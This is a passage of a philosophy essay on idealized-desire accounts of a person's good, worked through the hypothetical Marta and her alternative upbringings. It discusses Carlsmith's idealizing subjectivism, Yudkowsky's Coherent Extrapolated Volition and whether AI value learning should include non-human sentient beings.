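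Gwern also discusses a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell keeps the amnesia but changes the question. His judge compares the lives two at a time and says only which felt more satisfying to live. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one for each tie. Campbell expects all such judges to agree, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life. He may be right, but Marta could learn that the convent would be the most satisfying of her possible lives and still not want it. Campbell accepts that people want more than satisfaction, and remarks that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer.

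Some comparisons are easy. One commenter on Gwern's post contrasts a day of reading a good book with a day of being attacked by baboons. Marta would prefer the book whether she grew up in the convent, the city or the band. Another commenter suggests that where equally well-informed selves disagree, we could say that neither life is better for the person, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

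### The same two years in a different order

Even if Marta's idealized self could experience everything relevant, the order of those experiences might matter. Hubin suggests that one set of desires may have several admissible successors.

Suppose Marta's idealized self spends a year in the convent and a year with the herders. Let *q* be her taste for a still, settled life, on a scale from −10 to 10, starting at 0. A year in the convent moves *q* halfway from its current value to 8. But if she arrives with *q* below −3, the quiet maddens her and *q* falls by 2. A year with the herders moves *q* halfway to −8. But if she arrives with *q* above 3, the constant packing wears her out and *q* rises by 2. The numbers are invented, but people who have come to love one way of living often do find its opposite hard to bear.

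| Order | Start | After one year | After two years | What she then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent, then herders | 0 | 4 | 6 | The convent |
| Herders, then convent | 0 | −4 | −6 | The herders |

Both versions have the same starting psychology and have visited the same places. If *I₁* and *I₂* are idealization procedures that differ only in the order of the visits, then

*f(P, I₁, C) ≠ f(P, I₂, C)*.

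Further visits don't help. However often they repeat the two years, the version who started in the convent will never fall below 3, and the other will never rise above −3. Averaging 6 and −6 gives 0, which is where Marta began. Amnesia would give her one first impression that ends at 4 and another that ends at −4, but she would still need some taste of her own to compare them.

Sobel's ice cream taster can simply vary the order of the flavours, because toothpaste only interferes with a taste he already has. In Marta's case, the first year changes her taste, and neither order is a more accurate test of what she liked all along.

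The advice model solves part of the problem, because both idealized selves are advising the actual Marta, whose taste for stillness is 0. If each regards her own taste as Gibbard regards his dislike of spinach, and wants Marta to live whatever life suits Marta, they can agree that neither life suits her better at present. But a year in a convent can also change a person's ideals. If one version returns believing that everyone ought to pray, she will want Marta to pray whether or not Marta likes it. The advisors must also consider that either life would change Marta, and that she might end up glad of whichever one she chose.

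Velleman raised a more general version of this difficulty against Brandt. A person would need a considerably altered mind to know everything. Many different alterations would be enough, and they might leave her with different desires, so there may be no fact about what she would want if she knew everything.

The effects of order may wear off as the idealized selves learn more, but nothing guarantees it. It seems safer to say that Marta has a reason to do something when every acceptable order of experience would lead her idealized self to want it. All her possible idealized selves would presumably want her to stay healthy, keep some friends and avoid angry baboons. Where they disagree, the theory doesn't settle what she has reason to do.

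Another reply, from crazy88 and a co-author, is to let the different selves negotiate. In their parliamentary model, taken from Nick Bostrom, versions of a person who developed along different paths vote and trade with one another. Marta's nun, trader and herder selves might agree that she should trade for most of the year and spend each winter in the convent guesthouse. The model doesn't require amnesia, and it gives the selves a way to decide jointly. But no member has lived all the lives, and someone has to choose the members. If most of Marta's possible lives would drive her mad, a random choice might produce a parliament whose members are mostly mad. The two writers accept that the model may fail as a definition of what is good for someone, and offer it only as a way of finding out.

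### Carlsmith and the choice of procedure

Marta would also have to choose the parliament's voting rules. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that choices like this arise at every stage of idealization. He discusses a view he calls idealizing subjectivism:

*X is intrinsically valuable relative to A if and only if, and because, A would have certain attitudes towards X after some idealization procedure.*

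As in Sobel's definition of subjectivism, A's attitudes have to ground the value, not just track it. Carlsmith says something like idealizing subjectivism has been his best guess about metaethics, but he doubts it can provide the authoritative standard many people hope for.

He compares human beings with a robot whose only goal, making paper clips, is written in a particular place in its program. An engineer could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that the goal had not changed. People's values are a jumble of desires, habits and beliefs rather than a goal stored in one place, and idealization is supposed to make that jumble coherent. On this view, Marta's true values are whatever the right procedure produces, so nobody can object that a procedure has altered them.

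Carlsmith considers several ways to identify the right procedure, one of which is to choose whichever gives Marta full information, whatever she thinks about it. But he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert him too may regard it as brainwashing, though after reading it he would regard it as a revelation. Marta could likewise ask whether a long course of the convent's spiritual exercises would be brainwashing or revelation. Carlsmith also thinks that a fully informed being would be extremely strange, with a mind so much larger than ours that it might want things we could not understand.

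We might instead use the procedure Marta herself favours. In the city she has learned to hear both sides and argue the matter out, so her idealized self would do that for a very long time. But Marta may be torn between different ways of reflecting, and she may be wrong about which is best. Some people would choose a procedure that fixed their present beliefs for ever, and most of us want to be able to say that they made a mistake.

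The last possibility is to use the procedure that Marta's idealized self would favour. This is circular until we say how to idealize her, and it counts for little that a procedure would lead her to endorse it. She would probably come to see prayer as the way people learn what matters after decades of prayer, and to trust argument after decades of argument. She could insist on judging every procedure by her actual standards, much as we judge other worlds on the rigid reading, but a Marta from the convent could insist on hers too.

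Carlsmith sometimes imagines a more modest advisor, a ghostly version of himself that leaves his body and can travel anywhere in space and time. It has unlimited patience and can rewind history, change something and watch what happens. It could see, for example, how he would have turned out with a different upbringing. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. It starts with his present values, but it lives outside society and has nobody to impress. He expects it to become less interested in what happens to him as it sees how many other lives there are.

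Marta's ghost could watch her sing in the convent, haggle over pepper in the port and pull a calf out of a ditch. It starts with the psychology she formed in the trading city and learns about the other upbringings as information, so it doesn't have to change its character to fit each one. But it may never feel what the singing means to Marta as a nun. Taking the ghost out of society isn't obviously an improvement either. Marta enjoys her good name in the market, and a ghost with no neighbours might come to see that enjoyment as vanity only because it had nobody's respect to lose.

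Carlsmith then lets the ghost make copies of itself, meet other people and build a whole civilization for exploring what is worth wanting. He would follow its advice at first, but trust it less as it became more alien. At some point he would have to decide whether to keep treating it as an authority, and there would be no fact left to discover about whether he should. He concludes that our hypothetical selves are only possible advisors, and that the actual person has to choose which of them to listen to and how much. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

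### Whether this makes Marta's reasons arbitrary

If Marta can choose her own advisor, she might choose one who tells her what she wants to hear. For example, if she owes money to many people in the port, she could defer to the version of herself who spent fifty years in the convent and now thinks debts are a worldly illusion.

Carlsmith can criticize Marta if she is deceiving herself. If she wants to be honest with her creditors, choosing that advisor is a poor way to do so, and she can make this sort of mistake without any idealization. He also thinks that a person's possible idealized selves may agree about a great deal even if no single one has special authority. If almost all of Marta's idealized selves would want her to pay, it would be strange for her to pick the exception. But if she truly doesn't mind cheating people, and her more plausible advisors don't mind either, his view gives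 no further grounds for criticizing her.

Marta's choice is also arbitrary in that it depends on her upbringing. The Marta who grew up in the city tends to trust advisors who argue well. She learned this from her uncle, who took her in only because he lived nearest. In 1994 Michael Smith would have said that such an accident can't justify anything. Carlsmith accepts that her choice depends on an accident, but denies that it is like picking between two identical tins. Marta isn't indifferent between her advisors, and she can compare them by everything she now cares about. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary.

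This seems acceptable for the choice between the convent and the herders, since it would be surprising if every sensible person in Marta's position had to do the same thing. It is much harder to accept for cheating creditors. Smith's later theory separates the two cases in about the right way, if his argument works, because every ideal agent would want to help and not interfere wherever she grew up. Marta would then have the same basic moral reasons after any of the three upbringings, while her other basic reasons could differ.

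How much Marta should defer to an idealized self may also depend on how sure she is of what she wants. If she hardly knows, she has little to lose by following a long process of reflection. But if she is already sure that she wants to raise her children by the sea, the process could lead her to give up something she cares about. It would not console her much to learn that a different order of experiences would have led her back to that wish.

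### Growing up together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He asked what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more powerful than its makers. He proposed that it act on what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

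Carlsmith's ghost reflects alone, but Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to work out what people would become if they made every decision in isolation. People influence one another, and he wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them nicer, so nuns, traders and herders would develop their views together. Society is therefore part of the idealization procedure as well as a source of the desires that go into it.

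Yudkowsky allows that this may not lead to a single answer. He calls it "spread" when what someone would want is unpredictable, and "muddle" when her wishes conflict, as when she wants a banana only if she doesn't get one. He thinks a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent, and that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would adore cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, would justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not making everyone eat them. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, he wants the AI to leave the options open. This is also good advice for Marta, who could visit the convent for several years before taking a vow she can't undo.

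But people can grow up together in many different ways. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a very large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Each wish makes sense in the society that produced it. If the two societies merged, much would depend on which one taught the other's children. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation could leave out social influences that people judge not worth following, such as the most appealing trash television, but people already need values to make that judgment. A more recent post, *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, suggests that extrapolation may have no privileged endpoint unless there is a principled way to average the different results, trade between them or find where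 they overlap.

Yudkowsky's proposal also starts only from the wishes of humans. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares this with extrapolating only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company building the AI. Men might treat women fairly after enough reflection, but few people would want women's future to depend on it. Moret thinks that animals, and any digital minds that can suffer, would be in an even worse position because people generally care less about creatures unlike them, and he cites factory farming as evidence. The post on animal welfare adds that some people might still want wild nature or a pastoral life with real animals for its own sake, however long they reflected.

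One could answer that humanity has fairly clear boundaries, whereas nobody can say exactly which creatures are sentient. Humans who came to care about animals would also protect them, just as an idealized human might want the thinking bees to spare their brothers. Moret replies that animals would then matter only as much as humans turned out to care about them.

Adding animals to the base would require a way to find out what they want, and Carlsmith's doubts about idealization are especially strong here. He asks what an ant would value if it had full information, and whether someone deciding to put down a sick dog should consult a vastly intelligent being that used to be the dog. It would be more sensible to ask whether the dog is in pain. Moret's proposal can use evidence of that kind, since he wants the AI to consider sentient creatures' interests. But he accepts that the designers can't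 leave the AI to decide whose interests count or how to identify and combine them.
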